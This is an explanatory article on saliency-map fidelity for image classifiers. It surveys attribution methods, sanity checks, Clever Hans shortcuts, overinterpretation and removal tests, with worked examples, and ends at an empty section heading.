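# Fidelity of saliency maps: whether a map shows what an image classifier actually uses

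## Saliency maps and what fidelity means

A saliency map marks which parts of an image mattered to an image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories such as "boat" or "horse". The map gives each pixel a number, called its relevance, which software usually shows as a colour laid over the image. (Researchers on human vision use the same term for a map of where people look first.) Most current classifiers are neural networks with thousands or millions of learned parameters. Reading those parameters does not reveal why a network classified a particular photograph as a boat, so people often use saliency maps instead. Fidelity is the degree to which a map's relevance scores match what the classifier uses.

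Fidelity is always relative to a particular classifier. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues of two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. A deep neural network relied on the outline of the horse, while a Fisher vector model, an older design, relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. For the same tagged photograph, a faithful map of the network marks the horse, while a faithful map of the Fisher vector model marks the tag, even if a viewer finds that map less plausible.

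### What a classifier outputs

For each image, a classifier computes one number per class, called a score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier's confidence in the class being explained is the probability it assigns to that class. With two classes, a score of 4 for "boat" and 0 for "not boat" gives a confidence in "boat" of about 0.98.

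Confidence does not change in proportion to the score. If the boat score falls from 4 to 3, confidence falls only to 0.95, but if the score falls to 0, confidence falls to 0.50. Confidence also depends on the scores of competing classes. If the score for "not boat" rose from 0 to 4, confidence in "boat" would fall to 0.50 even if the boat score stayed at 4.

A map may therefore explain one quantity while the test tracks the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the score before softmax as the quantity to be explained in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, while Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) judge maps by changes in the probability after softmax in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

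### How saliency methods work

A saliency method takes a classifier and an image and returns a map. Most methods that appear repeatedly in work on fidelity belong to one of four families.

Gradient methods measure how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. In the version that Montavon and colleagues call sensitivity analysis, the relevance of pixel $i$ is the square of that rate, $R_i = (\partial f / \partial x_i)^2$, where $f$ is the score and $x_i$ is the pixel's value. They point out that this explains what would make an image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

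Relevance propagation distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total relevance to stay the same at every layer, so that the pixels' relevance adds up to the score. In one of their rules, each neuron receives a share proportional to its contribution in the forward pass.

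Class activation maps use the late layers of a convolutional network, which represent the image as coarse grids of detected features. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Enlarging such a coarse grid makes the map smooth and blurry.

Occlusion methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network. RISE, a 2018 method, applies thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the classifier's average confidence over the masked copies in which that pixel stayed visible.

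These procedures often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. Fidelity is the usual criterion for choosing among such maps.

### The definition

Tomsett and colleagues define the fidelity of an explanation as its agreement with the way the model really works. In terms of removal, they say a method with high fidelity gives high relevance to features whose removal greatly lowers the classifier's confidence in the class, and low relevance to features whose removal makes little difference. Both conditions are necessary. A map that gave every pixel the highest possible relevance would meet the first but fail the second. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance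 Coefficient* (2026) uses the same two expectations, that confidence should fall quickly when the top-scoring features are removed and hold steady when only the low-scoring ones are.

The claim that a map agrees with how the classifier works is separate from the claim about how the classifier responds to removal, though Tomsett and colleagues present the second as a restatement of the first. Agreement is a general claim about the relation between a map and a computation. The removal claim predicts the result of an experiment that anyone who can run the classifier can carry out, and that experiment tests the general claim. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, explain that the field needs such a test because checking relevance scores directly would require knowing each feature's true influence, which is rarely known. They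 call the effect of removal a proxy for that influence.

The proxy can mislead in either direction. A classifier may use something that removing pixels cannot isolate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of any one patch cannot show what the model relies on. Confidence may also fall for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the removed pixels. The experimenter must replace those pixels with something, most often black or the average colour, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that this introduces error because the model was not trained to handle such arbitrary pixels.

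### Where the term comes from

In the study of neural networks, fidelity began as a measure of agreement between two classifiers. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree that imitates it. The paper defines fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer, and accuracy as the percentage on which the tree is right. On a heart-disease data set, the tree had 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity. On a set of DNA sequences, its accuracy was higher than its fidelity, at 87.6% and 85.7%. This can happen because a tree is sometimes right where its network is wrong, and each such case lowers its fidelity.

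A saliency map does not classify anything, so it has no answers to compare with the network's. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, bridges the gap. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on these altered copies. The weights of the linear model serve as the map. The quantity that LIME tries to keep small, while also keeping the linear model simple, is

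$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on an altered copy $z$, $g(z')$ is the linear model's output given the list $z'$ of patches still present, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original image. Ribeiro and colleagues call the goal "local fidelity": the explanation must match the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one image. They add that complete faithfulness is often impossible for anything short of a full description of the model, and that features important near one image may be unimportant overall.

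Maps from gradients or relevance propagation have no such stand-in model. For these, Bach and colleagues proposed a removal test in 2015. They inverted pixels in images of handwritten digits, starting with the most relevant, turning black to white or white to black, and watched the prediction for the true digit fall. They called this pixel flipping. Tomsett and colleagues credit Bach and colleagues with the term "selectivity", but Montavon and colleagues named the property that pixel flipping measures "explanation selectivity" in 2017. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still uses the name, and applies selectivity to tables of data by treating each feature as a pixel.

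In their 2018 paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "faithfulness" for whether relevance scores indicate "true" importance, and "fidelity" for the requirement that learned concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. Tomsett and colleagues trace the word "fidelity", in the first sense, to this paper. They are right to credit it with the idea, since Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute the correlation between relevance scores and the drop in probability after removing features.

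Papers still use "fidelity" in different ways. *EvalAttAI* says that many recent works treat it as a synonym for faithfulness, but prefers to say that fidelity metrics measure faithfulness. That would give the general claim and the removal test separate names. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) instead defines "fidelity error" as the expected distance between a map smoothed with random noise and the unsmoothed map from the same method. The upper bound on this error grows in proportion to the amount of noise. Because the error only compares two maps, if the unsmoothed map misrepresents the classifier, a small error means only that the smoothed map misrepresents it in much the same way.

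### An example with four patches

A linear classifier makes the definition concrete, because its inner workings are fully known. Suppose an image consists of four patches, each with a single brightness value $x_i$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and that the score for "boat" is

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$$

while the score for "not boat" stays at 0. Patch $i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$ to the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola count this additivity among the reasons why linear models are interpretable. If "removing" a patch means painting it black, its removal lowers the score by exactly that contribution. The values below are invented. They add up to a boat score of 4 and a confidence of 0.98.

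| Patch | Value | Weight | Drop in score if blackened | Confidence afterwards | Map A | Map B | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sky | 1.0 | −1 | −1 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

This classifier recognises boats mainly by the water. Map A gives each patch its true contribution to the score, so its fidelity is perfect. Map B scores the hull highest and gives the water zero, but blackening the hull patch barely changes the classifier's confidence, while blackening the water patch cuts it almost in half. Many viewers would still prefer Map B because the hull is part of the boat.

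The correlation between relevance and the drop in score is 1 for map A and 0.07 for map B. The correlation between relevance and the drop in confidence is 0.95 for map A and −0.24 for map B. Even an exactly correct map doesn't correlate perfectly with the drop in confidence, because softmax compresses small changes near the top of the scale. The water contributes four times as much to the score as the hull, but removing it lowers confidence about sixteen times as much as removing the hull does.

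In this example the general claim and the removal claim coincide, because blackening one patch has the same effect on the score whatever happens to the others. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Even in the linear case, a patch's relevance depends on the colour that replaces it. If the experimenter paints patches mid-grey (0.5) instead of the black used in the table, the hull's contribution becomes $2 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$, and a map that is faithful with respect to grey gives the hull no relevance.

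### Why axioms do not establish fidelity

Some researchers have tried to justify saliency methods mathematically. They list axioms, properties that any reasonable explanation should have, and try to prove that a method satisfies them. Such a proof holds for every classifier and needs no experiment, but Tomsett and colleagues object that a useless method can also satisfy the axioms. Their example, taken from earlier work by Montavon, is a method that gives every pixel the same relevance.

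This method assigns each of $d$ pixels the same value, $f(x)/d$. The resulting map doesn't distinguish one pixel from another, but it still satisfies conservation, since its values add up to the score. In the boat image, each patch gets 1 and the total is 4, as it is for maps A and B. The map also satisfies continuity, the requirement that nearly identical images receive nearly identical maps. Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the image. For the uniform map, the total change across all pixels equals the change in the score, so the map is exactly as steady as the classifier. Finally, the method satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that any two networks that compute the same function receive the same map, because it depends only on the function's value.

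Bach and colleagues had made a related point about conservation alone, using a rule whose flaw is less obvious. For a linear classifier, the rule divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. On the boat image, it gives the hull 0.67, the sail 0, the water 2.67 and the sky 0.67, which again add up to 4. But the sky gets the same score as the hull as evidence for a boat, when it actually counts against one.

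Adding the "dummy" axiom, under which a feature with no effect on the output must receive zero, rules out the uniform map here, because the sail has zero weight. With a few more axioms from cooperative game theory, only one way of dividing the credit remains, known as the Shapley value. But computing the Shapley value requires a rule for what the classifier would output if only some of the features were present. Sarpong and Commey show that the standard candidates for this rule agree only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

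Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is true of the hull in the boat example, whose relevance is 1 if black stands for absence and 0 if grey does. But the sail has zero weight, so it has no influence whatever the replacement colour, and map B and the uniform map are both wrong about it. Maps can therefore disagree because they follow different conventions or because at least one is wrong about the classifier. When nobody can simply read off a network's weights, finding such errors requires running the network, which is why Tomsett and colleagues hold that fidelity must be estimated with the method, model and data in question.

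A uniform map can also win on a badly designed experimental measure. *DANCE* (2020) uses a "fidelity metric" that multiplies the image by its saliency map and records the classifier's confidence on the result. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, and *DANCE* warns that such a map would score best. Keeping the same number of pixels for every map avoids this problem.

### The fidelity of a method and of a single map

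Fidelity can describe a saliency method or a single map that the method produced. Tomsett and colleagues insist on the difference because existing measures assess methods, while someone about to act on a classifier's output usually wants to know whether the map on the screen is faithful.

Researchers usually assess a saliency method by scoring its map for each image in a test set and averaging the scores. Suppose two methods both average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one scores 0.5 on every image while the other scores 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest. A doctor who uses the second method on a single scan gets either an excellent guide or a worthless one, and cannot tell which from the average. Ranking methods by their averages has the same problem, because the method with the best average may do worse than another on a particular image.

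Some measures score a saliency method as a whole, not its individual maps. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) alters the pixels the method ranks as most relevant in all the training images, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. That may be enough for a developer choosing a method for a product. Decisions about single images require a measure that works for each map, but Tomsett and colleagues examined two widely used measures at that level and found that the scores can be statistically unreliable.

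## Fidelity and plausibility to a human viewer

People usually judge a single saliency map by looking at it. If the classifier's answer is "horse" and the map marks the horse, the map seems right. *EvalAttAI* uses the word "plausibility" for how visually convincing a map is to a human observer. A map with most of its high-scoring pixels on the object is more plausible than one that marks things a person would ignore. Plausibility depends on the map and the viewer, who can judge it without running the classifier, whereas fidelity depends on how the map relates to the classifier.

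Treating a plausible map as a faithful one rests on an argument that people rarely spell out:

1. People know which pixels show the class.
2. The classifier uses the same pixels.
3. Therefore, a map that marks those pixels is faithful.

If a saliency map highlights the pixels people use, and the classifier uses the same pixels, then the map is roughly right, though it could still rank the pixels in the wrong order. But people make saliency maps because they do not know whether the classifier uses the same pixels they do, so an argument that assumes it does cannot establish whether the map is right.

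### Where an object is and what identifies it

Even the claim that people know which pixels show the class is ambiguous. People can trace the outline of a handwritten 3, but identifying the pixels that make it a 3 and not an 8 is a different task. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* with three maps of the same 3. One is random, another marks every pixel of the digit, and the last marks the middle horizontal bar and the empty area on the left where an 8 would have a stroke.

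Samek and colleagues point out that the pixels marked by the whole-digit map are not enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9, even though the map looks sensible because it follows the digit exactly. An 8 contains most of the strokes of a 3, so any classifier that reliably tells them apart must respond to the gap where the 3 lacks a stroke, and the map leaves that gap blank.

Evidence for a class can therefore lie in the background. Someone who graded maps by how well they covered the digit would give full marks to the whole-digit map and penalise the one that marks the gap. Samek and colleagues say the map with the gap matches human intuition well, and it does for a viewer who asks what distinguishes a 3 from other digits. Two viewers can disagree about a map's plausibility just because they are asking different questions.

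### Whether classifiers use the pixels that people use

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with 84 neural networks on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. To learn which parts of an image people use, they took data from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. One player uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem important, while a partner tries to recognise the object as quickly as possible. The partner is a person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. The human map gives each pixel the probability that a player selected it.

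For the networks, Fel and colleagues used plain gradients as maps. They measured alignment as

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\rho(\text{human map},\ \text{network map})}{0.66}$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two maps, and 0.66 is the average correlation between the maps of two randomly chosen halves of the players. An alignment of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

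The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment of 22%, no better than BagNet33, which classifies only 63% of images correctly. As a control, Fel and colleagues used the average of all the human maps for every photograph. This average mostly marks the centre of the frame, yet only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than it did.

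A low score, however, may mean either that the network uses different pixels from people or that its gradients misrepresent what it uses. Fel and colleagues ran a further experiment that needed no saliency method. They showed 199 people photographs in which between 1% and 100% of the pixels chosen by Clicktionary players were visible against a background of noise. Each person had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the photograph showed an animal. The networks classified the same partial images, and Fel and colleagues compared how accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Here, too, the more accurate networks tended to resemble people less, and BagNet33 resembled them most.

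The partial images look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, which may explain some of the difference. People also chose all the visible pixels, so the experiment shows that networks use those pixels differently, but not which other parts of an image they use.

A network can be highly accurate and still resemble people. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with an added penalty for differences between the gradient map and the human map. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by 4%. The training probably changed which evidence the transformer uses, because the transformer also became more like people in the animal experiment, which was not part of its training. The higher alignment alone would be weaker support, since such a penalty could in principle reshape the gradients without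 changing that evidence.

Later work suggests that the gap has not closed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) uses three benchmarks to compare neural networks with primate perception and brain responses. The match once improved as networks became more accurate, but it has now levelled off and in some cases is getting worse. Linsley and Serre also co-authored the 2022 study, so the two results are not independent. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reviews related evidence, which is mixed. Training networks to match human importance maps improves object recognition, while training them to match human similarity judgements helps image retrieval but can harm classification.

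Classifiers do not generally use the same pixels as people, although many use some of the same ones. A map's plausibility is therefore weak evidence of its fidelity and, judging by these figures, weaker for the most accurate networks than for some older ones.

### Faithful maps that look wrong

The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015). On horses, the Fisher vector model had an average precision of 80.45%, and the deep neural network had 81.60%. The Fisher vector model's relevance map marked the bottom-left corner, where the tag was. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Nobody had noticed it in the data set of 9,963 images.

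A viewer who saw only the Fisher vector model's map could reasonably have concluded that relevance propagation had failed. Lapuschkin and colleagues ruled this out by editing the images. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model's prediction became much weaker, while the network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". Neither result depends on a saliency method, so they are independent evidence that the strange-looking map was faithful.

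Researchers call this kind of classifier a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

*Analyzing Classifiers* also describes a real classifier similar to the invented boat classifier of the previous section. The Fisher vector model's relevance maps for boats mostly marked the water below the boat, while the network's maps marked the boat. The evidence is weaker than for the tag, because Bach and colleagues did not edit the water out of the pictures. They did check the Fisher vector model's maps more generally, and found that replacing image features in order of relevance lowered the model's scores faster than replacing them in random order.

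A copyright tag is at least something a person can recognise once someone points it out. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, describe classifiers that can manage with pixels that mean nothing to people. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features. To look for it, they searched for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

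$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$, $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the mean colour, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. At each step, the search drops the pixel whose removal lowers confidence least.

Carter and colleagues used this procedure to keep 5% of the pixels, about 51, in each image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes. They then asked four people to classify 100 of the reduced images. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 10, and the human accuracy on whole images comes from earlier work.

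| Classifier | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained and tested on selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 |
| People | about 94 | 19.2 | – | – |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the selected 5% than about the whole images. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed only about 9% of an image, on average, to reach 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels lay on the edge of the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in a photograph of a traffic light.

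To test whether these pixels merely trick the network that selected them, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. The last column of the table shows that these did almost as well as networks that were given whole images. They conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns of the benchmark. This check is less decisive than it looks, because the original network also selected the pixels in the test images, choosing them to preserve its own predicted class. The positions of the remaining pixels may therefore reveal part of its prediction.

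A classifier that can reach its answer from a subset of pixels alone may still use the other pixels when it is given the whole image. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified just 25.8% of the first network's reduced images correctly. Different search procedures also found different sufficient subsets for the same network. Carter and colleagues therefore say only that a model may rely solely on the patterns in such subsets. If one does, a faithful map of it would look like nonsense, and a saliency method that favours what people expect to see would mislead them into thinking that the model works as intended.

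### Plausible maps that ignore the classifier

The opposite error is a map that looks right whatever the classifier does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests to detect it. They reasoned that if a map stays the same after everything the network learned is erased, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

The model randomisation test works as follows:

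1. Compute the map of an image for a trained network.
2. Replace the learned parameters of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Repeat this with each layer below until no learned parameters are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In Inception v3, this took 17 stages. A variant randomises a single layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

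The label randomisation test compares the saliency maps of a network trained on correct labels with those of a second network, trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it reproduces more than 95% of them. Since the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the second network can only memorise them, and on new images it does no better than guessing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. This gradient method produces crisp, attractive pictures by setting negative values to zero as it works backward through the network. In the model randomisation test, its maps did not change, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In the label test, they changed somewhat, but they still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit when the network had only memorised random labels. Guided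 Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

Two other methods had mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does something similar, but first averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank image to the real one. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out a bird in both kinds of map. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing the checks, and notes that for some of the others the similarity scores showed a change that was hard to see.

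An object such as a bird can remain visible in a saliency map because methods like gradient × input multiply the gradient by the image itself. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, where black has the value 0, every background pixel gets a relevance of 0. Only the strokes of the digit can receive any relevance, so the map has the shape of the digit even if the gradient is random. The method also can't mark the gap that separates a 3 from an 8, because the gap is part of the background.

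Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier at all. The maps most similar to it came from guided backpropagation and its variants. A very small network shows how a gradient map can come to resemble a drawing of edges. Suppose that a network passes a single 3 × 3 filter with weights $w$ over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is then

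$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region, the values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern of ones and zeros differs, so the gradient differs too, and the edge appears in the map. This happens even with random weights.

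Edges in a saliency map are persuasive because people can recognise most objects from their outlines. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, where a viewer who knows the answer is "bird" sees the outline of a bird and assumes it is the reason for the classifier's answer.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method is not necessarily useless if its map stays the same when a trained network is replaced with a random one. A trained network uses the strokes of a handwritten digit, and a random network may respond to them too because the image contains nothing else. If so, a faithful method should produce similar maps for both networks. The same could happen on ImageNet, where photographs often show a single object in the centre.

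In their view, the choice of task distorts the result, and the remedy is to compare the trained and random networks over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The probability is the chance that the image comes from task $t$. Adebayo and colleagues in effect considered only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network should use a part of the image that a random one does not.

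In one task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify what had been added and another to name the digit. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in all these tasks, and in the tasks with two objects it marked the one that determined the label. Plain gradients did equally well on the two-object tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason from these tests to prefer them to guided backpropagation. They present example maps rather than similarity scores, but because they designed the tasks, they knew which object each map should mark.

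In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested saliency methods by blurring the most relevant regions of 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation identified the regions that mattered to the classifier better than plain gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients did, even though it does badly in the model randomisation test. Several variants of relevance propagation showed the same pattern.

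Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. One of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, known as SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, which brings the factor close to zero. A method that ignored the classifier and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success in the test may have nothing to do with fidelity.

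The other part of the explanation is that a network with random upper layers keeps much of its old behaviour. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should give the grass no relevance before or after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that a group of weak signals contributes more than a group of strong ones once the weights above them are random. It gives about 3% for groups of equal size whose strengths differ by a factor of ten. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores before and after a layer was randomised were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

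Binder and colleagues have a stake in this, since several of them helped invent relevance propagation, but their point about noise follows from the formula. They accept that changing a network's parameters should change its maps. They advise using the test only to determine whether a method responds to the network at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

The argument about intact lower layers explains why guided backpropagation maps remain similar midway through the test, but not why they would still show no change when every layer is random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument could explain that case, if the random network also responds mainly to the object. The practical warning holds despite both objections. On ordinary photographs, a viewer cannot tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

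Researchers still sometimes read too much into passing the model randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new type of vision transformer, finds that its maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the marked regions. A random map would also have changed a great deal, so the result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters.

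### Pointing games and overlap with boxes

Some researchers grade maps by comparing them with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its most relevant pixel lies inside the outline. Other measures compute how much of the map's relevance falls inside it. *EvalAttAI* classes these localisation measures as measures of plausibility because, although the scoring is automatic, a person decided what counts as the right region.

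In the boat classifier example from the previous section, only map A of the three maps is correct. Suppose someone draws a box around the hull and the sail and uses it to grade the maps.

| Map | Share of positive relevance inside the box | Pointing game | Correlation with drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 20% | Miss | 1 |
| Map B | 100% | Hit | 0.07 |
| Uniform map | 50% | Tie | Undefined |

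The exactly correct map scores lowest on the localisation measure, below a map that carries no information, because this classifier recognises boats mainly by the water.

Boxes can serve a different purpose, which is to study the classifier. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues first checked that their maps did better than random ones in a removal test. Only then did they compute the ratio

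$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance outside the box}}{\text{average relevance inside the box}}$$

They read a high ratio $\mu$ as a sign that the classifier relies on the surroundings. The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios than the neural network, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky. If they had used $\mu$ to grade the maps, the same saliency method would have seemed good on one classifier and poor on the other. They also caution that boxes are imprecise, since the box around an aeroplane at take-off contains a lot of sky.

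A localisation measure can test fidelity if there is independent evidence that the classifier uses the object. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs come close to providing that evidence, because only one of the two objects determines the label. Such known-answer tests need purpose-built data. Even then, a bounding box doesn't show which part of the object matters, so a map that highlights a whole digit 3 would get full marks even if the classifier used only part of it.

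In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a test of fidelity should not use people's judgements of how good an explanation is, or labels in which people have marked the important parts of the input. Both measure whether the explanation agrees with people, and a model can be right for reasons that no person would give.

### What plausibility is good for

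Plausibility is useful for judging a classifier once there is separate evidence that the map is faithful. In the copyright tag example, the map looked wrong, but the edited images confirmed that it was faithful, so the fault was in the classifier and its training data. Carter and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a skin cancer classifier relied on the rulers that dermatologists place in photographs of suspicious spots. A saliency method that always produced plausible maps would have hidden both faults.

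A map also has to be readable. Scattered dots may accurately show what a classifier uses and still be useless to a doctor, so it is reasonable to prefer the clearer of two equally faithful maps. User studies are needed to test whether people make better decisions with clearer maps.

Networks can also be trained to produce plausible maps, as Fel and colleagues did using human maps. If a network learns to use the same evidence as people, its faithful maps will also be plausible. But plausibility and fidelity do not always improve together. *EvalAttAI* examined networks designed to withstand noise, which tend to have more plausible maps, and found that these maps were generally not more faithful by its own measure. Carter and colleagues likewise found overinterpretation in a network trained to resist deliberate manipulation of its input.

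Inspecting maps one by one can also miss faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes in their data set and missed a flaw in the deep neural network, the model that had seemed sound on horses. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue that filled the borders of images to make them square. They found this only after a program grouped maps with similar patterns, and they confirmed it by changing how the borders were filled, which strongly affected the network's output.

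## Removing pixels in order of relevance

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that a copyright tag mattered to a horse classifier by cutting the tag out of a photograph and running the classifier again. That edit tested one suspicion about one region. A removal test applies the same idea to a whole saliency map, cutting pixels in the order in which the map ranks them:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least relevant.
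2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its confidence.
3. Put a replacement value, such as black or random noise, in place of the highest-ranked batch of pixels.
4. Run the classifier again and record its confidence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next batch, keeping the earlier batches replaced, until the image is empty or a preset share of it is gone.
6. Plot confidence against the share removed, and reduce the curve to one number.

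If the map is faithful, the first batches contain the pixels the classifier uses most, so confidence should fall early. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the curve can be plotted for one image or averaged over a data set.

The result depends only on the order in which the map ranks the pixels. A map with relevance scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same curve as one with 100, 3, 2 and 1, although the second assigns far more relevance to the first pixel. The standard test also takes the ranking from the intact image and does not update it as pixels are removed, which matters when several pixels carry the same evidence.

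### Pixel flipping on handwritten digits

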